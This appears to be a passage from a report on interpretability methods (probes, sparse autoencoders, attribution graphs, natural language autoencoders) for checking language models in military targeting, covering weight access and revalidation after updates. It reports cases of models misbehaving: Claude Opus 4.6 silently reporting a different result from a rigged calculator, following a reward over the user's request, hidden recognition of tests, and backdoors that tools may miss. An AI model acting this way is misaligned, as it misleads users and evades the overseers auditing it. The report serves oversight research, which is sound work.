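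The substitute network is another weak point. Ameisen and colleagues tested one on an 18-layer research model. Without the error terms, their largest version predicted the same next piece of text as the original model on 50% of prompts, in a test set that excluded the easiest ones. Adding the error terms closes that gap on any single prompt, but nobody can interpret those terms.

People then have to interpret the result. In March 2025, Anthropic put this at a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Five intelligence reports could easily contain a thousand. If an analyst nevertheless needed only 2 hours for each recommendation, the cost of checking 1,000 of them would be:

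1,000 × 2 hours = 2,000 hours = 250 eight-hour shifts

If a quarter of the graphs were informative, the staff would get 250 useful explanations, or one per shift. Keeping up with the pace of the Iran campaign's first month, roughly 430 targets a day, would take about 108 trained people on duty daily. An operator with a few minutes for each building cannot use a tool like this, though an investigator with a week to study one disputed recommendation might.

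Better software has reduced some of the work of producing attribution graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a free library that produces graphs for popular open-weight models. It calculates the influences, displays the graph in a browser and lets the user set features to chosen values. It needs ready-made transcoders for the model in question, and training them takes a lot of compute up front. Deciding what the features mean and which of the many paths matter is still slow.

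### Sparse features against simple probes

Sparse features might still be useful without an attribution graph, as inputs to a detector. Many probes do much worse on data unlike their training examples. A detector that used a feature for a general concept, such as harmful intent, might generalize better, because the feature was learned from a huge and varied body of text instead of a few thousand labelled cases.

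Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this idea in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (March 2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests in forms absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe on the activations was close to perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar forms. Detectors built from a handful of sparse features did well on familiar forms but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the team had hoped for an advantage. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it still saw uses for them in exploring a model or finding flaws in a dataset.

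The likely reason is that a probe can use the whole activation, while a feature-based detector can use only the part the autoencoder preserves. If the concept of interest lies partly in what the autoencoder discards, or is spread over dozens of features with slightly different meanings, a few features cannot recover it.

That result comes from one task, but other work supports it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders often failed to generalize. However, in 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire described a commercial system, deployed with the Japanese internet company Rakuten, that used probes built on sparse features to detect personal information in text. It seems fairly clear that military staff who know which fault they are looking for should try a plain probe first, and use sparse features when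 they don't know what to look for.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that appeared to respond, because a scan contains so many measurements that some will match any pattern by chance.

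*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that tools for inspecting neural networks have a similar problem. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a sound method should find no explanation in it. Yet researchers have obtained plausible results from such networks with input attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and some causal methods. Heap and colleagues, for instance, found apparently interpretable sparse features in untrained language models. A list of named features therefore does not by itself establish that the model learned the concepts they seem to stand for.

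The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network and ask how often chance does as well. Let T be a score for how well the explanation fits, and B the number of randomized copies:

p = (1 + number of copies whose score is at least T) ÷ (B + 1)

If staff tried 20 copies and none matched the real model's score, p would be 1 ÷ 21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy matched it, p would be 2 ÷ 21, or 0.095, which would be weak evidence that the explanation reflects anything the model had learned.

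In the paper's own experiments, this test removed or shrank several findings. At every layer of BERT, an older language model, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But none of them did significantly better than the same probe on 100 randomized copies of the model, because the words alone carry much of the sentiment and even random layers pass it on. Probes for parts of speech beat the randomized copies only in the middle layers. The experiments didn't cover sparse autoencoders or attribution graphs, so for those methods the paper offers a recommendation and other people's results.

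The test would probably also take more compute for attribution graphs. Refitting a probe on a randomized copy of the model takes seconds, but a strict version of the test for Anthropic's method would require training a new transcoder on each copy. The paper suggests controls that need less compute, such as scrambling the activations at one layer, but each answers a narrower question.

Beating a random network is only weak evidence that an explanation is right, as the paper acknowledges, because several different explanations of a trained network can fit equally well. Suppose one feature registers the fuel claim in report D, another registers the fuel claim in report E, and the model answers "depot" if either is active. On files where both reports appear, an explanation that contains only the D feature reproduces every answer, and so does one that contains only the E feature. The two are equally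 simple, so preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. A tester could tell them apart by forcing the D feature on in a file that mentions no fuel. The model would answer "depot", which the explanation with only the E feature fails to predict. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which of the thousands of possible interventions would separate the rival explanations.

When several explanations fit the evidence, the paper recommends reporting all of them, along with how much they vary when the data or settings change. It also recommends that researchers state whether they claim a feature causes the answer or only predicts it. A vendor could provide most of this information in a page, and a buyer could ask for that page before paying for any tool that displays "the model's reasoning".

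### Whether the tools will become reliable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan for AI models and set Anthropic a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites the same essay's estimate that reliably understanding what happens inside models would take 5 to 10 years. The memo treats this as a warning, because some experts expected AI to match people across most tasks as early as 2027. If that happened first, a government would have to field systems it could not inspect or fall behind.

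Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied the next month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He doubted that any current approach, including testing a model from the outside, could give high confidence that a very capable system is safe. Interpretability tools leave errors that nobody can interpret, and a search that finds nothing may have missed the problem. He still saw value in the research and would use the tools as one safeguard among several.

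Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest, because Amodei was predicting progress and Nanda was mostly describing what finding no problem can prove. Lindsey and colleagues, who work for Amodei, concede Nanda's point. They see a very significant likelihood that their method would miss computation that matters for safety, so they say finding no problem should reduce concern only modestly.

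A clean result from a weak tool lowers the chance of a hidden fault only modestly. Suppose, as an invented example, that staff think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and their tool would detect such a fault a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance falls to 0.075 ÷ 0.975, or 7.7%. With a tool that detects 95% of such faults, it would fall to 0.005 ÷ 0.905, or about 0.6%. The dispute is over whether research can produce the second kind of tool, and how soon. A positive finding is much more useful than a clean result in either case, because staff can confirm it with a causal test.

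By the end of 2025, Nanda's team had turned towards what it called pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by measurable progress on specific problems. Much of the work in 2026 fits that description. Google's probes for cyberattack requests, which came out of this kind of research, are far simpler than an attribution graph. Zhang and colleagues survey more than 200 papers and treat features and graphs chiefly as ways to locate part of a model and then change it, for instance to reduce bias or save computation. They still recommend causal tests to confirm the results of methods that need less computation. Other researchers have trained models to describe activations in sentences, which could reduce the hours of reading but adds another model that can be wrong.

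Some 2026 results are less encouraging. Some new models do part of their reasoning in activations instead of written steps, which would make inspection more valuable because there is less text to read. The revised version of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites two 2026 studies of such models, in which the apparent intermediate thoughts often did not cause the answers.

Amodei's target year begins in less than three months. The best-known figures for his company's method, success on a quarter of prompts and a few hours of work on each, date from March 2025 and describe a model from 2024. The Federation of American Scientists wants federal agencies to prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes use, but concedes that ranking systems by interpretability is still difficult. Until someone can rank them, a military buyer would do better to ask the vendor for a current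 success rate, with failures counted, on files like the depot's.

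## Tools that translate activations into sentences

An activation verbaliser is a language model that describes another model's activations in sentences. For the depot, it might describe the activations at the word "warehouse" as "army storage site, still in use". An operator could read this as easily as the model's own rationale, without the hours that an attribution graph takes. But a language model would have written both texts, and the verbaliser's description, like the rationale, could be a fluent guess.

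### Putting questions to an activation

Researchers can record an activation from the model under study, insert it into the verbaliser's input in place of one piece of text, and ask the verbaliser what the activation contains. The answers are much better if researchers first train the verbaliser on activations from conversations in which they already know the answer, such as what instruction the model had received. Karvonen and colleagues call the trained verbalisers activation oracles.

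The wording of a question can suggest an answer to the oracle. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that small changes in wording moved their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Similarly, an oracle could answer yes to "Did the model treat report B as out of date?" because the question made that sound likely.

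### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, works without being asked a question. It consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers record an activation, h, at one point in a text and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. The verbaliser receives h and writes a description of four or five short passages.
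3. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces its own list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to reduce the error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns to come closer to h, and the verbaliser earns a reward for descriptions that lead to small errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (reconstructor's error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

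If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The error does not measure whether the descriptions are readable English, and in some early runs they turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. So Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage, and began by training both models on the resulting summaries. In later training, a penalty discouraged the verbaliser from drifting from that style. The style of the descriptions therefore comes partly from a third model's guesses about how a language model thinks.

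### Findings from the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This suggested that the model had wrongly concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. An oracle would probably have missed this problem, since nobody suspected it and so nobody would have known what to ask.

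In another test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported that. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

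The reconstructor also makes a causal test possible, because it can turn an edited description back into numbers. While Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to finish on "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and calculated a change to the activation:

change = rebuilt activation from the edited description − rebuilt activation from the original

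Adding a scaled version of this change to the model's activation made the line end in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect on Opus 4.6.

In a second experiment, researchers offered Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applied the corresponding change to the activations, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme, because the edit did not contain the word "odd". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about its situation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept only that the activation affected the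 choice. The edit might work like an extra line in the prompt, which would affect a representation of the instructions in the same way as a belief. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Signs that the model recognised a test

The best-known figures concern how often a model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of coding tasks, and on 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding. The figure was under 1% for ordinary claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

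To get such figures, the researchers picked 50 random points in each response, generated a description at each, and had a language model grade the descriptions. A single flagged description was enough to count the whole response. This rule magnifies small rates. If each description had a 0.6% chance of being flagged, independently of the others, the share of flagged responses would be:

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ = 26%

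A chance of 0.02% would give 1%. These figures are only illustrations, because real flags probably cluster, but they show that 26% is not the model's degree of belief that it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

For a coding benchmark, Anthropic's own coding sessions are a fairer comparison than general conversation. The method flagged 2 of 50 such sessions (4%), and both were discussions about designing evaluations. Fifty sessions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the benchmark's 26% is well above 4%. The measure also changed as expected when researchers rewrote test questions to look more realistic, or pushed the activations towards or away from the idea of being tested.

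The method can also miss cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the method detected test recognition less often than the model stated it, probably because the 50 points seldom fell near the relevant passage. Šekrst and Geld also point out that an activation registering only an artificial prompt or benchmark formatting would have moved the measure in the same way. Probes for test recognition had the same problem with layout.

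### Why a good reconstruction can contain false sentences

The descriptions often contain false details. One for the rhyming prompt quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring points were more likely to be true. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and checking findings by other methods. Writing quality fell during training, while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

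This can happen because the training error measures the distance between two lists of numbers. A sentence affects the error only by changing the rebuilt list. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two claims, that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the second, which explains what the activation does, could be false without raising the error.

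*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a published autoencoder for a model with 7 billion parameters. The reconstructor, which turns a description back into numbers, served as a stand-in for a human reader. Each comparison checked which of two descriptions produced numbers closer to the real activation. The original description beat descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Against copies of itself with one claim made false, such as one that replaced "trademark" with "copyright", it won only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with chance for a sample of 35 conversations.

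On average, falsifying one claim increased the angular error by 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. The reconstructor already missed the real activation by about 22 degrees, so a single false word made almost no difference. In the depot case, "army warehouse" and "furniture warehouse" might reconstruct the activation about equally well, although the difference decides whether the building could be a target.

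This test used one small autoencoder, and all the claims were about the conversation, so a reader can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones. But the pattern was noisy, and deleting false claims related to the text also increased the error more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that claims help the reconstructor when they are close to the subject, and that true claims help more mainly because they are usually closer.

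Direct supervision can reduce false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, ended training with a short phase in which a language model grader rewarded claims that the text supported and penalised those that it contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially, but the descriptions became vague when they used this supervision throughout training. The grader can also check only claims about the text, not claims such as "the model ignored the date", which are the reason for looking inside the model.

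### A second fluent author

The verbaliser is partly independent of the rationale. It receives one activation, not the rationale or the five reports, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this leaves it less room to work out a plausible story. But it starts as a copy of the model under study, so it inherits the same training. In their exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, they note that the autoencoder's starting weights already contained knowledge of the documents used to create the fault, which may have helped it name the fault. A verbaliser copied from a poisoned model might instead describe the planted association as ordinary reasoning.

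A separate model used to translate activations into sentences, called a verbaliser, brings its own knowledge to the task. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier kinds of verbaliser on questions such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3, a trained verbaliser answered 64% correctly and an untrained one 38%. The same model also scored 64% when given only the original text and no activations. When the verbaliser had facts that the model under study lacked, it tended to fill in answers from its own knowledge. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) likewise lists the verbaliser's learned language patterns as a possible source of plausible but unsupported details.

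Anthropic's newer method has better evidence on this point. Bazzani and Mossing trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked it to judge things like an essay writer's native language. It was nearly always more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay, so the descriptions contained information that the model had but could not report. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the descriptions might add little for a stronger reader.

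The results are worse for predicting what would change an answer. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change a certain behaviour. Access to a natural language autoencoder, an activation oracle or sparse features did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The tools affected its answers, but helpful and misleading readings cancelled out. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

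Bazzani and Mossing ran into the same limit when they used descriptions to judge whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither their improvements nor training beyond the early stage helped. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input. If so, better descriptions would not reveal whether the depot classification depends on report B, but removing B and running the model again would.

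### Checks that separate reading from guessing

Assurance staff can start with a text-only baseline, in which they give another language model the five reports but no activations and ask it what the first model was probably thinking at the word "warehouse". If the second model also writes "army storage site, still in use", the verbaliser's sentence adds little evidence, even if it is true.

They can then swap activations. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of this check for a related tool, replacing the activation while keeping the list of candidate concepts fixed and testing whether the ranking changes. For the depot, staff could write 20 pairs of files that differ only in whether report B notes the end of the army's lease. They would record an activation after that point in each file, generate the descriptions, and ask a reader who cannot see the files to match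 each description to its version. A reader who was guessing would get 15 or more of the 20 pairs right about 2% of the time.

Passing this test would show that the lease affects the descriptions, but not that it affected the classification. To check that, staff need to compare the model's answers to the two files. They could also edit the description, apply the resulting change to the activation, and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. These checks take much longer than reading a sentence, and the autoencoder itself needs a lot of computing. Training one for a model with 27 billion parameters took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. The autoencoder writes about 500 tokens (short pieces of text) for each activation, so describing every point in a 1,000-token file would produce half a million. Staff therefore have to choose which points to describe, and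 may choose the wrong ones.

### What a model can put into words

Some of a model's processing may not be available for any verbaliser to describe. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues studied this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how an activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), this identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space. The paper's title refers to a theory that a small part of the human brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning.

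In Anthropic's example, once the concept "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude could still converse fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost its more complex reasoning. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), discusses what the finding implies about consciousness, but the depot case does not depend on that question. If the step from "warehouse" to "depot" is an automatic association, it might bypass the representations that the model can report.

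Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own method. A model with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other tools can detect it. They are unsure whether their autoencoders would find the trigger, so a description that mentions nothing suspicious does not rule out that an adversary has poisoned the model.

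### Four sentences about report B

Suppose that an autoencoder wrote these invented sentences about the activation at "warehouse" in report B.

| Sentence | Status | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "Military property record, army storage" | True, but visible in the text | Read B |
| "The record mentions a fuel tank behind the building" | False | Read B |
| "The army still uses the building" | Possibly the model's assumption, possibly the verbaliser's | Compare with a text-only baseline and swapped activations |
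| "The model gives the record little weight because it is old" | False, if "warehouse" settled the answer | Remove B, or change its date, and run the model again |

The last sentence is the most dangerous, because it would falsely reassure an operator who was wondering whether to open B. The training error is unlikely to reveal the mistake, since a true version might differ by only a few words. The mistake can be exposed without the autoencoder.

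The third sentence is the most useful, even before anyone has confirmed it. Attribution could show that "warehouse" mattered, but staff would still have to think of possible reasons. The description gives them one to test, which is that the model treats an old record as proof of present use. If the tests confirm this, staff have found a fault that could affect every outdated site record in the system, much as the references to Russian led Anthropic to its faulty training data. An operator with only a few minutes and no way to run the tests would have just another plausible explanation they couldn't verify.

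## Access to weights and revalidation after model updates

A tester can check what a verbaliser writes about report B by rerunning the model without B or by editing the model's activations, and both require access to the model. When a commercial model runs on a classified network, several organisations hold different parts of that access. Each new version of the model also puts earlier results in doubt.

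### What each level of access permits

Anyone who holds the weights can obtain activations, probabilities and outputs. Access to training data is separate, because a tester could have the data without the weights.

| Access | Tools it adds | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Testing what rationales predict; removing a report and counting how often the answer changes | Each altered file needs many runs |
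| Output probabilities | Leave-one-out and Shapley scores from one run per altered file; the model's own probability as a warning | Some vendors withhold the probabilities |
| Activations | Probes; sparse autoencoders; a verbaliser that someone has already trained for this version | Reading activations does not let a tester change them |
| Weights and gradients | Integrated gradients; attribution graphs; causal tests on features; training a new verbaliser | The tester needs computers that can run the whole model |
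| Training data | Tracing a fault to the examples that caused it; searching for poisoned examples | Vendors rarely release it |

Even the top row can be hard to use. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chat portal for unclassified work, has no API through which other software could call the model, according to an unnamed official quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Staff there could still test the five reports by pasting them in by hand, but six versions of the file with 20 repeats of each would mean pasting 120 times for one building.

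A vendor could also run a probe itself and pass on only the score. The department would receive a warning without access to activations, but it would depend on the vendor for both the model and the check.

### Who holds the access

The military's systems have no connection to the internet, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico, so a copy of the weights must be stored inside the classified network. The Pentagon may still have no right to examine that copy. After its first agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that he would have liked to know whether the companies had supplied their raw weights.

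Contract records contain no answer to his question. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's amended agreement of February 2026 places company engineers with military commands and includes a section on "System Oversight" that the government redacted entirely. The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section.

Fitting a probe requires activations, files and correct labels in one place, and no one party is likely to manage it alone. The vendor knows the model best but may never see the files. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the Minab strike, he said he did not know. An integrator such as Palantir sends the files to the model and receives its answers, and perhaps its probabilities. The department owns the files and is best placed to learn what a building really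 was.

One solution is for a vendor to fit a probe to a benchmark dataset for military uses, which the companies may receive under the 2025 agreements. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She was discussing risk forecasts, but the objection also applies to a vendor's probe. The department could partly address it by testing the probe on labelled cases that the vendor has never seen.

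Better still, the department could require an interface that exports activations, then fit its own probes. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026) already requires program managers to enforce modular interfaces that outsiders can use without the main contractor's help. It doesn't mention activations, so the department would have to write access to them into the contract.

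Guidance issued in October 2026 lets buyers ask vendors about training, evaluations and safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that the information will vary with the contractor's relationship to the model's developer. An integrator may therefore have little to disclose. The White House rules behind the guidance don't apply to national security systems, although agencies may choose to follow them there.

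### Models a ministry can run itself

With an open-weight model, a ministry has every level of access in the table except, usually, the training data. It can keep one version for years and rerun old cases on it. It can also ask an outside laboratory to study the same weights without sharing classified files. Researchers developed many of the tools on open models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, so a ministry could build on existing work.

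Nvidia and Reflection, two of the companies the Pentagon approved for classified networks in May 2026, make open models, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same day that Reflection had not yet announced a commercial product.

An adversary can download open weights too, build similar probes, and search for reports that mislead the model without raising an alert. Private fine-tuning and a secret probe would make this harder but not impossible. The ministry would also need its own computers and specialists, and it would give up any performance advantage that closed models have on its tasks.

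Inspecting an open model in place of the closed one that gives the answers would not solve the lack of access to weights, because the sentence scores that Chlenski and colleagues compared often did not carry over from one model to another.

### Why a reading belongs to one version

A probe has one weight for each activation in the model it was fitted to. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September 2026 that Maven had stopped using Anthropic's models months earlier and that its users had tried ChatGPT and Grok. A probe fitted to Claude would be useless on either. The models may have different numbers of activations, and even if the numbers matched, the fifth activation in one would not correspond to the fifth in the other. Sparse features and verbalisers have the same limitation.

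Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, creates a less obvious problem because the old probe still runs. The toy probe described earlier gave 0.73, enough for an alert, for activations of 2.0 and −1.0. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activations for the same file to 1.0 and −0.4, while the probe stays the same:

0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.5) × (−0.4) − 1.1 = −0.1, so p = 0.475

The score is now below the threshold of 0.5, and the alert disappears even if the model makes the same mistake.

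Compression, which stores each weight with fewer digits so the model fits on smaller machines, probably shifts activations less, but it could still change many alerts if many scores lie near the threshold. An integrator can also shift activations without changing the weights, by rewriting the standing instructions that accompany every file.

Input attribution needs no refitting, because the tester simply reruns the new version. Staff have to retest rationales as well, since the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured differed widely between models. After an update, assurance staff could check a probe as follows:

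1. They run the new version on a fixed set of files for which they know the right answers, and save its answers and activations.
2. They label the new answers as sound or flawed. The old labels no longer apply, because the new version makes different mistakes.
3. They test the old probe on the new activations, and keep it only if it catches as many flawed answers with no more false alarms.
4. Otherwise they refit it on some of the files, choose a new threshold, and test it on the rest and on files from another headquarters.

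A small test set can hide a large drop in performance. If a probe catches 90% of 50 flawed answers, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50) = 0.083

The true rate could easily be 82%. With 900 flawed answers, the margin of error shrinks to about 2 percentage points. But if 2% of real recommendations are flawed, finding 900 means reviewing 45,000. That would take 105 days at the Iran campaign's pace of 430 targets a day, assuming one recommendation per target. It would take longer with a better model, because reviewers would need 90,000 recommendations if only 1% were flawed. Exercises with planted faults are the only quick alternative.

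### Thirty days and eight vendors

In the January 2026 strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to agree on a schedule with vendors that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He made this a primary criterion for buying models. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes the rule as required adoption, but the wording requires only that deployment be possible, not that every headquarters switch. Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate blockers.

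Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation defeats the purpose of speed, because operators won't trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped. Michael argues for flexibility because a military tied to one model could be stuck with it after rival models overtake it. Both concerns are reasonable, and when the current model has a working probe, the decision to update can depend on how many flaws would go undetected in each version. Suppose the old version makes 20 flawed recommendations in 1,000 and its probe catches 90% of them, while the new version makes 10. The old version would leave 2 flaws undetected, and the new one would leave all 10 if it had no working probe yet.

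| Version | Flawed, per 1,000 | Caught by the probe | Left undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version with its probe | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| New version without a probe | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If analysts can check every alert, the department is better off keeping the old version until it has a probe for the new one. If they can't, the new version is safer. Running the old probe on the new version would be the worst option unless staff had first tested it on that version, because operators might be reassured when the probe flags nothing.

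Later policy still pushes for speed but includes a provision that assurance staff could use. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This could alert staff that a probe needs retesting, but the memorandum doesn't define "materially", so a vendor might not treat compression as a material change. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum also requires new models to be deployed within a month, but the published text contains no such deadline. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to update their buying procedures and to submit standard test methods for review before any publication.

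Practice seems slower than the 30-day target. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) called the integration long-anticipated. In October, Michael ordered a study of how vendors get authorisation on classified networks and how AI models are managed, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

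Staff could gain time to refit interpretability tools by starting before a model's release. A June executive order asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days early, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. With the 30 days after release, staff could have up to 60 days. But the testing framework is unpublished, so it's unclear whether early access includes activations or whether the Pentagon's own testers could use it.

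Revalidation work grows with the number of vendors. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the number approved for the highest-classification networks rose from one to eight on 1 May 2026, and the Pentagon has not expanded its evaluation staff and facilities to match. Newsmax's report that day named seven companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Some of these mainly host other companies' models, so there may be fewer models that need their own probes than vendors, though several versions of one model could be in use at once.

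### Plans to train on classified data

Until 2026, military language models could read classified files but did not learn from them. In March of that year, the Pentagon was discussing plans to let companies train military versions of their models on such files, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The article relies on an unnamed official quoted by MIT Technology Review. The training would take place in accredited data centres. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with clearance. The Pentagon planned to test models on unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

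Later documents don't show whether this training has begun. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, the updated OpenAI agreement still refers to mission-focused models, but large parts are redacted. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports obtaining a contract document calling for a special version with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a draft and the final agreement omits the phrase.

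Training a model on classified data would make inspecting it more useful but harder. A model trained on past site records might learn to treat "warehouse" as a sign of military use, and assurance staff would want to catch that. But tools fitted to the public version might no longer work, and outside researchers could not study the military version. Punto Informatico reports that experts worry a model could reveal classified training data to staff without the right clearance. A verbaliser or a list of sparse features could also reveal that data, so the tools would need the same protection as the model.

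### Storage and computing

Saved activations take far more space than the files that produced them. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, computes 8,192 activations for each token at each of its 80 layers, and each activation takes 2 bytes. If the five reports come to 1,000 tokens, one layer produces:

8,192 × 2 × 1,000 = 16.4 million bytes, or about 16 megabytes

The table extends this to 430 files a day.

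| What staff save | Per file | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | About 5 kilobytes | 2 megabytes | 0.8 gigabytes |
| Last token, all 80 layers | 1.3 megabytes | 0.6 gigabytes | 0.2 terabytes |
| Every token, one layer | 16 megabytes | 7 gigabytes | 2.6 terabytes |
| Every token, all 80 layers | 1.3 gigabytes | 564 gigabytes | 206 terabytes |

Saving the activations from one layer is practical, but the staff would have to know in advance which layer they would need. They could instead save each file's text, instructions and settings, keep a copy of every model version, and recompute the activations on demand. A copy of Llama 3.3 70B takes 140 gigabytes. If four model makers each released six versions of that size a year, the 24 copies would take 3.4 terabytes. For closed models, this would work only if the contract required the vendor to keep old versions available, including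 after a dispute like Anthropic's.

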